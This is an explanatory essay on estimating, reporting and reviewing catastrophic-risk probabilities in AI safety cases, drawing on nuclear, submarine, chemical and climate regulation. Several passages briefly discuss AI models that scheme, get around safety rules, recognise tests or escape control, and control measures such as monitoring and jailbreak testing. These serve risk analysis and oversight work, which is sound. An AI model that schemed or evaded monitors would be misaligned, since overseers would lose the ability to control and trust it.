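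SUBSAFE uses the term "objective quality evidence" for statements of fact that someone can verify through observation, measurement or testing, such as a record of the material in a pipe or the pressure a hull section withstood. According to Touzet and colleagues, the Navy doesn't use probabilistic risk assessments for certification because nobody can verify them. The Navy also separates responsibility for design, for materials, and for construction and testing, so that each can be checked independently.

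The Navy does estimate probabilities for new technology that has no such record. Touzet and colleagues cite an analysis of lithium-ion battery fires that estimated how likely different scenarios were. Engineers used the estimates to guide their design choices, but the estimates did not replace the evidence needed for certification.

The only US nuclear submarine lost at sea since Thresher was USS Scorpion in 1968, which had not been certified under SUBSAFE. This record is impressive, but submarine design and training also improved, so SUBSAFE may not be the only cause. Even 4,000 submarine-years without a loss would only support a 95% upper bound of about 1 in 1,300 on each submarine's annual risk of loss. SUBSAFE also deals with a narrow danger, and engineers understand its physics well.

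### How five industries combine both approaches

Touzet and colleagues compared how five industries use probabilities and deterministic methods:

| Industry | Deterministic part | Use of probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant withstands specified accidents plus a single equipment failure | Analysts estimate the frequency of thousands of accident sequences |
| Aviation | An aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of takeoff | Airlines and manufacturers rate hazards by probability and severity |
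| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known vulnerabilities by severity, largely ignoring how likely an attack is | Simulations estimate the yearly financial loss |
| Finance | Banks undergo tests against a specified severe recession or market fall | Models estimate the chance of losses above a given size |
| Submarines | Verified evidence shows that the hull stays watertight and the crew can recover from flooding | Analysts estimate risks from new technology |

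They conclude that every industry combines the two, and that AI developers should too. The balance differs widely. Banks rely mainly on probabilities and use stress tests as a backstop, while the submarine program does almost the opposite.

The comparison is persuasive for nuclear power, aviation, finance and submarines, where a company can fail a specified test. It is weaker for cybersecurity, because a severity score by itself doesn't require a fix. The comparison also doesn't show how much of each industry's safety comes from the combination.

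Touzet and colleagues go further and argue that some AI harms are so severe that their probability must be zero, which would require deterministic proof. Practice in the other industries doesn't support a demand that strong. A reactor that passes every design-basis test can still have an accident, and even SUBSAFE provides only "maximum reasonable assurance". These examples do support the more achievable goal of requiring certain protections regardless of the estimate.

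### What AI developers can guarantee

Deterministic analysis is difficult for AI because engineers understand a reactor's cooling system far better than anyone understands a large model. Touzet and colleagues identify three obstacles:

- A general-purpose model can do so many things, including some that nobody expected, that developers can't write a complete and stable list of credible accidents.
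- A model can find ways around a safety rule, so a clearly defined limit may still not hold.
- Developers can't directly test for some catastrophes, such as losing control of a model, and don't know which measurements would reliably warn of them.

They recommend more research on provably safe AI and on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposals for guaranteed safety are part of the same effort, but nobody can yet prove that a large general-purpose model will avoid catastrophic behavior.

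Developers can more easily set firm requirements for the systems around a model. Several already exist or have been proposed:

| Requirement | Source | What it leaves uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Only highly vetted users get advanced cyber capabilities at the second tier | METR's template | Whether a vetted user misuses them or someone steals an account |
| Thousands of hours of attempts produce no universal jailbreak | METR's template | Whether attackers find a method that the testers missed |
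| Monitoring can pause a training run automatically | OpenAI's training guidelines | Whether the monitor notices the dangerous behavior |
| Training can't continue if a model recognizes tests too often | OpenAI's training guidelines | Whether developers can measure how often it does |

These requirements are deterministic because a developer has to meet them even if it estimates that an attack is very unlikely. They are weaker than the nuclear equivalents because passing them depends on tests of behavior that nobody fully understands. The jailbreak requirement, for example, relies on the same kind of evidence as a run of trials without a failure.

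A developer could also adopt a version of the single-failure criterion. It would switch off each safeguard in turn, have a red team attack the system, and require the remaining safeguards to prevent serious harm every time. With four safeguards, this takes four rounds of testing, or ten if the developer also tests every pair. OpenAI applied the same principle when it concluded after the Hugging Face attack that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. The test doesn't require an estimate of how often a safeguard fails, but it can miss an attack that defeats all of them at once.

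SUBSAFE's rule on evidence would be easier to copy. A log showing that a monitor was running, or a test that an outside team can repeat, would count as objective evidence. An expert's opinion that a model probably has no harmful goals would not, although it could inform the risk estimate. Such a rule would make it harder for developers to use a low risk estimate to excuse a missing safeguard. It would also exclude much of what developers know about the most severe risks, so they would still need an estimate for dangers that no test covers.

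## Whether conservative rules lead to better decisions

A margin or a floor raises the reported risk but may not improve the decision based on it. Risk analysts have argued over this since at least the 1980s, mostly when assessing chemicals that may cause cancer. Some want to build caution into the estimate, while others want an unbiased estimate, with caution applied openly in the acceptance threshold.

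Adding a safety margin to risk estimates can give the same results as lowering the risk threshold. If an analyst multiplies every estimated risk r by the same factor k, the rule kr ≤ t passes the same systems as the rule r ≤ t/k. For example, multiplying every estimate by ten and using a threshold of 1 in 10,000 is the same as leaving the estimates alone and using a threshold of 1 in 100,000. The choice matters when the margin differs from one system to another, or when whoever sets the threshold doesn't know how conservative the estimates already are.

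### The case for a cautious estimate

In the early 1990s, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed how the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimates health risks, and its members disagreed about how cautious the estimates should be. *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (Finkel, 1994) defends the position of those who wanted the EPA to use whichever scientifically plausible assumption gives the higher risk estimate.

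He compared the decision to catching a plane. A traveler who might face either no line or a 20-minute line at the ticket counter allows more than ten minutes, because missing the plane is much worse than waiting at the gate. Similarly, underestimating a health risk kills people, which is worse than wasting money by overestimating it. The difference is larger for an AI catastrophe, because a company can release a safe model after a delay but can't undo the harm from a catastrophic one.

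Finkel also thought that researchers put more effort into showing that chemicals are less dangerous than assumed than into showing that they are more dangerous. A cautious starting point makes use of this, because the people who want a lower figure will look for evidence to support it. AI developers have a similar interest in low figures. If several factors are each set slightly too low, multiplying them can give a figure that is far too low, and reviewers could not detect the error from decades without a catastrophe.

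Some people think these problems make accuracy a secondary goal. Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, argues that abundant caution matters more than perfect calibration when the outcome is a catastrophe. He doesn't want AI companies to offer "clever arguments" that the probability of doom is 1 in 10 billion, or regulators to demand such figures. He also collected safety targets from other fields. One is a US standard for hospitals and other essential buildings, which sets a target of at most about a 1 in 10 million chance per year of a sudden failure that spreads through the structure.

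Targets like this are good evidence that society demands very low risk elsewhere. But they set strict thresholds rather than inflating the risk estimates, so they support caution but don't show that it should be built into the estimate.

### The case for an unbiased estimate

In *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), Nichols and Zeckhauser argued that cautious estimates can make people less safe. Suppose substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but analysts overestimate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A. If the two are competing pesticides, a regulator who bans B will increase the use of A and cause more cancer.

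Their second example shows why a high percentile can mislead even when the analyst's beliefs are sound:

| Chemical | What the analyst believes | Highest plausible risk per year | Mean risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The risk is certainly 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| B | There is a 95% chance of no risk and a 5% chance that it is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

Chemical B is half as likely as chemical A to give someone cancer, but a person who wants to be safe may choose A because its worst-case risk is ten times lower. Risk aversion doesn't justify that choice, because either chemical leads to one of the same two outcomes, cancer or no cancer. The same reasoning applies to two AI systems that could cause the same catastrophe.

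It doesn't settle how to compare disasters of different sizes. Nichols and Zeckhauser doubted that 1,000 deaths in one accident are worse than 1,000 separate deaths. They argued that if society does think the single accident is worse, it should give those deaths more weight in the decision and leave the probability estimate unchanged.

They also described a real case, the EPA's 1985 decision to tighten its limit on lead in gasoline. The EPA estimated that the tighter limit might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics objected that the change could increase benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from workers who breathed concentrations more than 1,000 times higher than those in ordinary air. For lead, it had counted only effects documented near current exposure levels, and had left women out of its estimate for adults. The comparison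 was therefore biased toward keeping the lead. The bias did not change the outcome, partly because even the cautious benzene estimate was under four cancer cases a year from service stations.

Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted analysts to report several estimates with the probability that each is right, and policymakers to use the mean. They acknowledged that at some steps in the analysis nobody could judge these probabilities objectively, so regulators would have to rely on experts' opinions. This reliance is a serious limitation for AI, where experts disagree widely and many work for the developers.

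### When an uneven margin picks the more dangerous system

The same reversal can happen with AI. Suppose a company has to choose one model to run a hospital network's software. It has used one candidate for two years and knows its failures fairly well. The other has a new design. The company's rule is to double the estimate for a well-studied system and multiply it by ten for a novel one. In the invented figures below, the best estimates are means:

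| Candidate | Best estimate per year | Margin | Reported risk per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established model | 4 in 100,000 | 2 times | 8 in 100,000 |
| New model | 2 in 100,000 | 10 times | 20 in 100,000 |

The company keeps the established model and accepts twice the expected risk.

The company can make the opposite mistake if it applies no margin to the new model. Suppose the best estimate for the new model is 6 in 100,000, but the company applies margins only to dangers it has tested for, and it has not tested the new model for any. The reported figures are then 8 in 100,000 for the established model and 6 in 100,000 for the new one. If the company switches to the new model because of these figures, the expected risk rises by half, from 4 to 6 in 100,000.

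Someone who favors margins could reply that a new system needs a larger one because analysts are more likely to have overlooked something. That is a good reason to raise the new model's estimate, but the increase should match how likely an oversight is and how much harm it would do. The raised figure is still a best estimate. The tenfold margin in the example is applied on top of an estimate that already includes this increase.

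### The research council reports

*Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, part of a 1994 National Academies report by a committee that included Finkel, discusses the EPA's "default options". These are standard assumptions that analysts use when nobody knows which scientific model is right. For example, the EPA normally assumed that cutting a low dose of a carcinogen by a factor of 1,000 cuts the risk by the same factor.

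The committee supported defaults because without them analysts might choose whichever model made regulation politically convenient. It wanted the EPA to adopt principles for choosing defaults and for departing from them. But it could not agree on whether those principles should favor caution or the estimate most likely to be true, and concluded that the choice was a question of policy.

Two other members, Roger McClellan and Warner North, answered Finkel in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. They accepted cautious defaults but objected to keeping one merely because it was still plausible and gave a higher risk estimate. They argued that if the decision-maker receives a single cautious number, whoever chose the assumptions has effectively made the decision.

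They also reused the airport example, and suggested that most travelers would rather hear that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, with a 20% chance of a 10- to 30-minute delay and a less than 5% chance of taking over an hour. Travelers can then decide for themselves how early to leave. This argument is persuasive when the traveler can trust the forecast, but weaker if the forecast comes from a taxi company that earns more when people leave late.

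The 1994 report influenced the EPA's 2005 cancer guidelines, in which the agency told analysts to examine the available evidence first and use a default only where that evidence was insufficient. This made it easier to replace a cautious assumption with good data, but people could still disagree about how much evidence was enough.

The National Research Council's later report *Science and Decisions* (2009) addressed that question. It recommended keeping a default unless the evidence for an alternative was clearly superior, and reporting how the choice changed the estimate. It also pointed out unstated defaults, such as treating a chemical as harmless because nobody had tested it. The new model above went without its margin in the same way. The two reports made analysts' assumptions easier to see and challenge, but they did not show that the resulting decisions saved more lives.

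### How nuclear regulators moved to best estimates

From 1974, US rules for reactor cooling accidents required engineers to use specified pessimistic assumptions. For instance, they had to assume the fuel would give off 20% more heat from radioactive decay than a standard formula predicted. In 1988, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) also began to accept realistic models if engineers quantified the uncertainty and showed a high probability of staying within the limits. The 95/95 criterion became the usual way to do this.

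The realistic models predicted more accurately how an accident would develop. They also tended to predict lower temperatures, while the limit on the fuel cladding stayed at 2,200°F. Some companies used the larger gap between the predicted temperatures and the limit to increase their plants' power output or change how they arranged the fuel. The reform gave regulators better information but also let companies use up part of a margin that the old assumptions had hidden.

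The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission could defend allowing best estimates in place of cautious assumptions because researchers had spent years running large experiments, including cooling accidents in a small test reactor in Idaho. The results showed that the required assumptions overstated the temperatures. AI developers have no comparable experiments on catastrophes. A regulator that replaced their cautious estimates with best estimates would have less evidence about how much protection it was giving up, and might need to tighten the threshold to compensate.

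### When the worst outcomes dominate the calculation

One way to set the threshold openly is to compare the loss L from a catastrophe with the benefit B of deploying the system. Deployment is worthwhile on average when the probability of catastrophe is below B/L. This works only if L has a definite value.

The economist Martin Weitzman questioned that condition in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His argument combines two assumptions. First, an extra dollar is worth more to people who have less. Under a common version of this, if consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, an extra dollar becomes worth 100 times as much. Second, limited data leave a "fat tail", in which extreme outcomes become less likely only slowly as they get worse. The probabilities below are invented:

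| Consumption falls to | Probability | Value of an extra dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 of today's level | 1 in 1,000 | 100 times | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 times | 1 |
| 1/1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 times | 10 |

Each outcome is ten times less likely than the one above it but contributes ten times as much to the total, so the total has no limit. People should then be willing to give up almost everything today for a little more security in the worst case. Weitzman called this the "dismal theorem". If each outcome were instead 1,000 times less likely than the one above it, the contributions would shrink and the total would be finite.

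Weitzman didn't think society should literally pay an unlimited amount. He noted that an analyst can make the total finite by assuming a limit on how bad the worst outcome can be, but the answer then depends heavily on that limit, which is hard to justify.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and the value of an extra dollar grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. The second condition implies that people would pay any price to remove even a tiny chance of extinction, for example from an asteroid, and they clearly don't. Nordhaus also argued that governments can learn as the climate changes and adopt stricter policies before the worst happens.

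His first objection applies to AI too. With an unlimited loss, the acceptable probability B/L is zero, so the rule would forbid every system with any chance of catastrophe and could not help anyone choose between them. His second is weaker for AI, because a developer may get little warning before losing control of a model. But Weitzman's point about the limit still holds. Anyone who derives an AI risk threshold from costs and benefits has to state the worst loss they counted, because raising it from 10 million deaths to 8 billion lowers the acceptable probability by a factor of 800.

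### Whether AI companies could meet a strict standard

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote the forum post with the 3% scheming example described earlier. He proposes 0.25% as a roughly acceptable level of existential risk over an AI company's lifetime. If, within four years, companies build AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all mental work, he thinks they have less than a 20% chance of being able to show they meet such a standard.

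Greenblatt sees two main obstacles. Companies would have to protect their models from theft by the most capable governments and deal with scheming. One approach to scheming is "control", restricting and monitoring a model so that it can't cause a catastrophe even if it is scheming. Greenblatt gives about a 40% chance that companies couldn't use control to cut the risk tenfold without becoming uncompetitive. Joshua Clymer is more optimistic and thinks developers with a couple of years for careful research could be more than 95% confident that a superintelligent system is safe. But a 5% chance that the system is unsafe would still be 20 times Greenblatt's limit.

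Greenblatt considers safety cases for a less demanding standard, such as a 1% or 5% risk, more realistic, although companies would probably still need the same security. He doubts that these safety cases would change much. He thinks companies would probably continue even if they believed they were imposing a 5% existential risk each year, and that some would stop if the figure were above 50%. He also argues that a relatively responsible company should often not pause alone, because it could use its models to reduce the risks that others create.

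Greenblatt therefore gives priority to tests that could produce clear evidence of danger over tests that are useful only for supporting a safety case. This is sensible advice if companies will go ahead anyway, but it is a weaker argument against strict standards that a government can enforce. Greenblatt says that optimism about regulation could change this conclusion.

His argument also implies that cautious estimates are of limited use. If an unbiased estimate already puts the risk at 3% and the limit is 0.25%, the system fails with or without an added margin. The outcome then depends on whether anyone stops the company from using the system.

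### Whether severity is crowding out probability

Other critics think that the AI debate is already too cautious. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* (September 2026) argues that people will accept almost any sacrifice to prevent an outcome once they think it could mean extinction. It says that an outcome's severity reveals little about its likelihood, and that decisions should rest on probability. Its model is the work physicists began in 1942 to check whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. They took the danger seriously, worked out that the reaction could not sustain itself, and went on to test the bomb.

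Experimental evidence suggests that vivid harms distort judgment. Reason's *Fear Factor* (2011) describes an experiment by Cass Sunstein and Richard Zeckhauser in which students were willing to pay four times as much to avoid a one-in-a-million risk after hearing an emotional story about cancer. The atmospheric calculation is a less helpful comparison for AI, because the physicists had a theory they could use to work out how fast the air would lose energy, and nobody has an equivalent theory for how a large model will behave.

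An essay in the Breakthrough Journal recommends examining how a catastrophe could actually happen and what assumptions lie behind precise-looking figures. The essay, by longtime critics of apocalyptic environmental claims, finds no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. It still treats misuse as a serious risk, and notes that a nuclear war would be unthinkable even if it did not cause extinction. A safety case that follows this advice would focus on specific disasters, such as an attack on a power grid, for which analysts can at least test some of the steps.

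In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI existential risk don't come from any validated method, and that a government must be able to justify restrictions on people's freedom to the people it restricts. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls such claims unscientific because nobody can verify or falsify them, according to World Journal's *AI可能殺光所有人類、美中競賽不能停？*, which summarizes reporting by The Guardian. *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist, also says that the percentages create an illusion of precision, but argues that even minuscule odds are worth discussing when the stakes are so high.

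These critics object mainly to alarming figures, but their reasoning applies equally to the reassuring ones that Zamalloa-Chion objects to. If no valid method can show that the risk is 10%, none can show that it is 1 in 10 billion. Rejecting all such numbers doesn't settle whether to deploy a system, so someone still has to decide whether the developer must prove it safe or the regulator must prove it dangerous.

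### What the disagreement turns on

Nichols and Zeckhauser were writing about government scientists, who don't profit from the chemicals they assess, but an AI developer often estimates the risk of its own product. Wilson (1998), in *Default and Inference Options*, reports that risk analysts were divided over "hard" defaults, which policymakers set and which only substantial evidence can replace. One advantage of hard defaults is that they limit the estimator's discretion. That argument is strong when the estimator is a developer and much weaker when it is an independent body with full access to the model.

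The threshold also has to be independent of the risk estimate. The National Academies' *Environmental Decisions in the Face of Uncertainty* (2013) notes that expert reports since 1983 have stressed the distinction between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. Some philosophers object that analysts can't avoid value judgments, because choosing a model requires them to consider how bad an error would be. Brian MacGillivray replies that analysts should describe the uncertainty and leave explicit value judgments to the decision stage. His approach suits a regulator with its own threshold. But a developer that sets both the estimate and the threshold can add a tenfold margin to the first and loosen the second tenfold, which cancels the margin.

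Caution in either place can cause harm if it delays something useful. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that a strong demand for precaution is paralyzing, because doing nothing also creates risks. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, find that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about approving a harmful drug and too little about withholding a useful one.

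Suppose an AI system would save 10,000 lives a year through better medical care, and waiting a year to deploy it would halve the chance that it causes a disaster that kills 10 million people. The delay saves lives on average only if that chance is above 1 in 500. If the best estimate is 1 in 5,000, waiting prevents about 1,000 expected deaths, but 10,000 people die whom the system would have saved. Adding a twentyfold safety margin to the estimate would raise the reported risk to 1 in 250 and make the delay look worthwhile. Zamalloa-Chion would reject the premise, since he sees no looming threat that only superintelligence could prevent. Someone who thinks a disaster would also do permanent damage to civilization could justify waiting too, but should include that damage in the estimated loss.

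The two sides also disagree about whether better evidence will lower the risk estimate. In McClellan and North's example, the EPA's default method put the upper bound on the cancer risk from formaldehyde at 0.016 for people who breathed one part per million. Measurements in rats reduced this to 0.0028, and measurements in monkeys reduced it to 0.00033, a 48-fold drop overall. McClellan and North feared that a rule favoring the highest plausible figure would discourage such research.

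But in 2024 the EPA completed a new assessment, based on cancer in exposed workers, that brought its estimate back up to about 0.013 after an allowance for exposure in childhood, close to its original figure. Better evidence narrows the uncertainty, but it can also show that the cautious assumption was about right.

Finkel distinguishes the "level" of conservatism from the "amount". A rule that always uses the 95th percentile keeps the level the same, but the amount it adds to the estimate shrinks as the evidence improves. A fixed tenfold margin doesn't shrink, so a developer gets no credit for reducing the uncertainty. Under either rule, a developer that commissions all the research can choose studies that are likely to lower its estimate, so a reviewer should also ask for tests that could raise it.

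## Writing the estimate into the safety case and reviewing it

A developer that has estimated a tail risk must decide how much of the analysis to show in the safety case. A single number is easy to compare with an acceptance threshold, but readers can't tell from it how uncertain the estimate is or which rule produced it.

### From naming a hazard to a family of curves

Paté-Cornell (1996), in *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, describes six levels at which an analyst can treat uncertainty. The table applies them to an invented AI model that could help someone attack a power grid:

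| Level | What the analyst provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The hazard | The model could help someone attack a power grid |
| 1 | The worst case | The whole country loses power for a month |
| 2 | A plausible upper bound | The worst attack that experts can reasonably expect cuts off one region for a week |
| 3 | A best estimate | Attacks cut off an average of 500 people a year |
| 4 | One risk curve | The yearly chance of cutting off at least 1,000 people, at least 10,000, and so on |
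| 5 | A family of risk curves | Several such curves, one for each plausible set of assumptions |

Level 0 can be enough when the decision is obvious and has little downside, for instance if the developer can remove a dangerous tool without losing anything. Levels 1 and 2 describe how bad an attack could be but not how likely it is, so they can't show that a risk is below a probability threshold. Level 3 gives a number without its uncertainty.

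Only level 5 separates uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge. This takes a lot of work, and Paté-Cornell discusses when it is justified. An AI developer could reasonably reserve it for risks near the threshold, where the spread between the curves could determine which side the risk falls on.

### Bands and words

Experts who can't defend a precise probability can sometimes defend a range. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a method by Wisakanto and colleagues that reports risks in bands. Assessors review a system's capabilities, knowledge, tools and access, and the parts of society it could harm. They trace the routes to harm forward from the system and backward from the harm. They then rate each risk on standard scales, record the assumptions behind the rating, and combine the ratings in a report card.

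Britain's National Risk Register, which Touzet and colleagues give as an example, plots bands of likelihood against bands of impact. Readers can then compare dangers as different as pandemics and cyberattacks.

Bands avoid false precision, but they can hide large differences. If a band runs from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000, risks of 1 in 900,000 and 1 in 11,000 get the same rating, although the second is about 80 times higher. A band can show that a risk is acceptable only if the top of the band is at or below the threshold.

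Giving the estimate only in words is worse, because this can hide disagreement about the odds. In 1951, American intelligence analysts wrote that a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that he had meant a chance of about 65%. His colleagues had all approved the phrase, but they had meant anything from 20% to 80%.

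*The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) tested how people in 24 countries interpret the phrases that the UN's climate panel uses for likelihoods. People generally gave probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended, but their answers moved closer to the panel's definitions when a numerical range appeared beside each phrase. Safety cases involve much smaller probabilities than most of those phrases describe, and readers have even less experience with probabilities that small.

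SLAC, a particle accelerator laboratory in California, defined "extremely low" as a probability between 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000, and "incredible" as anything lower (SLAC, 1996). It left "incredible" events out of its accident analysis, so the exact boundary mattered.

### One invented case under every rule

Suppose the acceptance threshold for a catastrophe is 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000 per year. A developer's risk model gives a lognormal distribution with a median of 0.000001 and a 95th percentile 30 times higher. The regulator has set a floor of 0.00001. The developer thinks there is a 1% chance that its risk model is wrong. It also has evidence that isolation and monitoring would keep the risk to at most 0.01 in that case. Using the formulas from earlier sections, the results are:

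| Figure | Calculation | Risk per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | From the risk model | 0.000001 | Passes |
| Mean | 8.5 × the median | 0.0000085 | Passes |
| Mean with the floor | The larger of 0.0000085 and 0.00001 | 0.00001 | Passes |
| 95th percentile | 30 × the median | 0.00003 | Passes |
| 99th percentile | 123 × the median | 0.00012 | Fails |
| Mean plus model error, with the cap | 0.99 × 0.0000085 + 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.00011 | Fails |
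| Mean plus model error, without the cap | 0.99 × 0.0000085 + 0.01 × 1 | 0.01 | Fails |

The developer could truthfully report any of the first four figures and pass. Three of them assume the risk model is right, and the floor is too low to change the result.

Possible model error accounts for about 92% of the total in the sixth row. Even if the developer cut the modeled risk to zero, the total would still equal the limit of 0.0001. If the developer instead showed that the risk stays below 0.001 when the model is wrong, the total would fall to about 0.00002. The developer should therefore work on isolation and monitoring before refining its risk model.

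The system fails only narrowly, though. If the chance of model error were 0.9%, the total risk would be 0.000098 and the system would pass. Nobody can tell a 0.9% chance from 1%, so the author should show a range. The total is about 0.00006 with a 0.5% chance of model error and about 0.0002 with a 2% chance. The author should conclude that the developer has not shown the risk to be below the threshold. Claiming that the risk is 0.00011 would be as overconfident as claiming that it is 0.000001.

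### What the author should report

The author should first define the event, the period and the exact version of the system. The figures can then follow in a fixed order, shown here with the invented case:

1. **The best estimate and its distribution.** The mean is 1 in 120,000 per year and the median is 1 in 1,000,000. The 90% range runs from 1 in 30,000,000 to 1 in 33,000.
2. **An upper bound and its assumptions.** If the risk model is right, the developer is 95% confident that the risk is no more than 1 in 33,000.
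3. **The allowance for model error.** A 1% chance that the model is wrong, with the risk then capped at 1 in 100, brings the total to about 1 in 9,200.
4. **Any floor or margin, on a separate line.** The regulator's floor raises the modeled figure to 1 in 100,000 and does not change the result.
5. **Scenarios without a number.** For example, the developer has not estimated the risk that a government steals the model.
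6. **What would change the figure.** The total would meet the threshold if the chance of model error were below about 0.9%. The developer will withdraw the estimate if isolation fails in any test.

The third figure should appear in the summary, next to the first. *Fixing the Cracks in the Crystal Ball* (Rae, Alexander and McDermid, 2014) warns that readers forget the conditions attached to an estimate. An analyst may write that the risk is 1 in 100,000,000 a year if the failure rates hold and the model is correct, but the audience may remember only the number.

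The fourth line lets a decision-maker remove or replace a margin, so the decision-maker chooses what risk is acceptable, as the National Academies recommend.

An earlier report that the National Academies cite advises authors not to play down uncertainty and to disclose disagreements among scientists. So if two of the developer's experts put the median ten times higher than the others did, the author should show those two experts' estimate separately. Some people take such openness as a sign of honesty and others as a sign of incompetence, but a reviewer who later finds an undisclosed disagreement will have good reason to doubt the rest of the safety case.

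### What the reviewer should check

Rae and colleagues sort the flaws in quantitative risk assessments into four levels. At the lowest level, the record is too incomplete for anyone to reconstruct the analysis. At the second, mistakes dominate the result, and at the third, they are about as large as the real uncertainty. At the fourth, competent experts still disagree, but only because there isn't enough data or scientific knowledge to settle the question. Reviewers should check the record first, since gaps in it can hide every other flaw.

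The next check is whether the method is accurate enough for the decision. If a limit is 0.000001 and the estimate is 0.0000008, the estimate has to be accurate to within 0.0000002. Rae and colleagues describe exercises in which several teams assessed the same industrial plants from the same data. Their estimates often differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and sometimes by as much as a million.

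In the invented case, the threshold is only about 12 times the mean. If AI risk models vary as much as those plant assessments did, a second team could easily get a result above the threshold. The plant teams chose their own methods, so a standard method might reduce the spread, but AI developers don't have one yet. A reviewer should ask for at least one independent estimate made without knowledge of the first.

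Some warning signs are visible in the numbers or in the history of the document:

| Warning sign | How it might look in the invented case | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A figure just under the threshold | The developer lowers the chance of model error from 1% to 0.9%, and the total becomes 0.000098 | What evidence justified the change? |
| A rule chosen after the result | The developer calculates both percentiles and reports the 95th, which passes, not the 99th, which fails | When did the developer choose the rule, and where did it record the choice? |
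| A margin applied twice | The developer multiplies the 95th percentile by five to allow for expert disagreement that the distribution already includes, and gets 0.00015 | Which uncertainty does each margin cover? |
| Independence assumed without argument | The risk model and the cap depend on the same tests | Could one mistake make both wrong? |
| No trigger for revision | The estimate has a date but no conditions for withdrawing it | What would make the developer recalculate? |

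An honest estimate can fall just below a limit by chance, but a developer can also keep adjusting uncertain inputs until the system passes. The Lewis Committee, which reviewed an early study of US reactor safety, saw "a pervasive regulatory influence in the choice of uncertain parameters". With a dated log of every change to an input, reviewers could check whether the developer had adjusted its figures in this way.

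Falsely assuming that failures are independent can produce absurdly low failure probabilities. The lowest that Rae and colleagues had seen was 10^−72, for a mechanical containment system. That figure came from assuming that twelve restraining bolts would fail independently, and it is exactly what results if each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing. But one bad batch of steel could weaken all twelve. Rae and colleagues also cite a review of 609 aircraft accident and incident reports, 11% of which clearly involved a common cause.

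Other flaws appear only when a reviewer compares the document with the system. In one assessment that Rae and colleagues reviewed, one section listed a hazard as acceptable because of a protective measure, but another showed that the engineers had abandoned that measure because of technical problems and had not replaced it. For an AI system, a reviewer should confirm that every filter and monitor included in the calculation is running in the version that people will use.

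The list of hazards needs the same scrutiny. Rae and colleagues report a study that compared hazard analyses for chemical plants with later accidents and incidents at the same plants. The analysts had missed many of the hazards and did worst on management and design problems. An AI safety case that covers jailbreaks thoroughly could similarly omit a misconfigured test or an employee who disables a monitor to meet a deadline.

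Such checks reduce the chance of a bad estimate, but Rae and colleagues acknowledge that evidence on how well expert review works is limited. They also describe their four levels as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson's criticism that safety cases encourage confirmation bias applies even to honest authors, because someone who has to show that a system is safe has little reason to search for evidence that it isn't. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016) compares safety cases with other ways of certifying systems, which differ greatly in the evidence they require.

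The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes the official review by Charles Haddon-Cave, which called the aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The safety case was full of errors and missed the main dangers. According to MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, the review treated the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. Haddon-Cave's advice was narrower. He wanted safety cases to focus on managing risk instead of assuming safety.

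Supporters of safety cases also take the criticism seriously. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins consider the risk of confirmation bias credible, though they reject some other objections as based on false premises, such as the belief that engineers write safety cases only at the end of development. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research showing that a safety case free of this bias is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce.

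The bias is especially dangerous for tail risks because the inputs leave so much room for judgment. In the invented case, the author could pass without falsifying anything, since looking a little harder for reasons to trust the model than to doubt it could be enough to lower the estimated chance of model error from 1% to 0.9%.

One remedy is for a second team to write an opposing case, which argues that the risk is above the threshold. The team needs the same access and evidence as the author, and its pay should not depend on the outcome. It only has to find one large enough error. If the developer improves its isolation and reduces the total to 0.00002, for example, the team could still defeat the safety case by showing that it omits a scenario with a yearly probability of 0.0001. The author then has to answer each objection in writing, and a reviewer reads both documents.

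Joshua Clymer and his co-authors suggested something similar, called "risk cases", in their 2024 framework for AI safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases. That history is a good reason to keep the safety case, but it is weaker evidence against using both, since an opposing case directly addresses a bias that the safety case can't correct by itself.

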